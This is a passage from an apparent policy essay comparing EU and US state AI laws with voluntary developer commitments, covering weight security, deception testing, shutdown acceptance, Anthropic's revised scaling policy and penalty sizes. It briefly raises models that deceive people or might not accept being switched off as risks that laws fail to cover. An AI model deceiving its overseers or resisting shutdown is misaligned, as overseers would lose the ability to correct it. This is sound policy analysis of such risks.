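| Adapted norms | Weight security, capability tests, labels | Unpenalised reasoning, model welfare |
| No adequate counterpart | None | Shutdown, tests for deception, research thresholds |

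The middle row depends on European law. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and protect them against theft, and it requires marks on AI-generated content. The American laws require large developers to describe how they test and secure their models, but set no standard for either.

The bottom row oversimplifies slightly. The state laws require developers to report some deception by models, but not to test for it. The EU Code names loss of control as one of four risks that its signatories must always assess, and a company could hardly assess that risk without checking whether its model deceives people. Still, no law on the list requires a developer to build a model that accepts shutdown or to watch for a doubling in the pace of research.

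This pattern means that companies can most easily change the rules that depend most on AI. It does not show that the voluntary commitments matter less. Legislators had decades of experience with audits and incident reports, so they could copy rules that already worked. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will accept being switched off, and a law requiring proof might produce only paperwork.

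Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The revised policy, which took effect in February 2026, gives the same reason in more detail, saying that if a careful developer stopped and others did not, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it also supports passing a law that binds all developers.

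Voluntary promises about testing have a mixed record too. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access for this testing.

The state laws turn some of developers' promises into legal duties. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company puts a promise about shutdown or deception in its framework, the state can enforce that promise even though legislators didn't write it.

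The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may also leave some promises out of the framework. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a threshold that appears only in the scaling policy may not be enforceable under that law. A $1 million penalty is also less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the laws' $500 million revenue cutoff.
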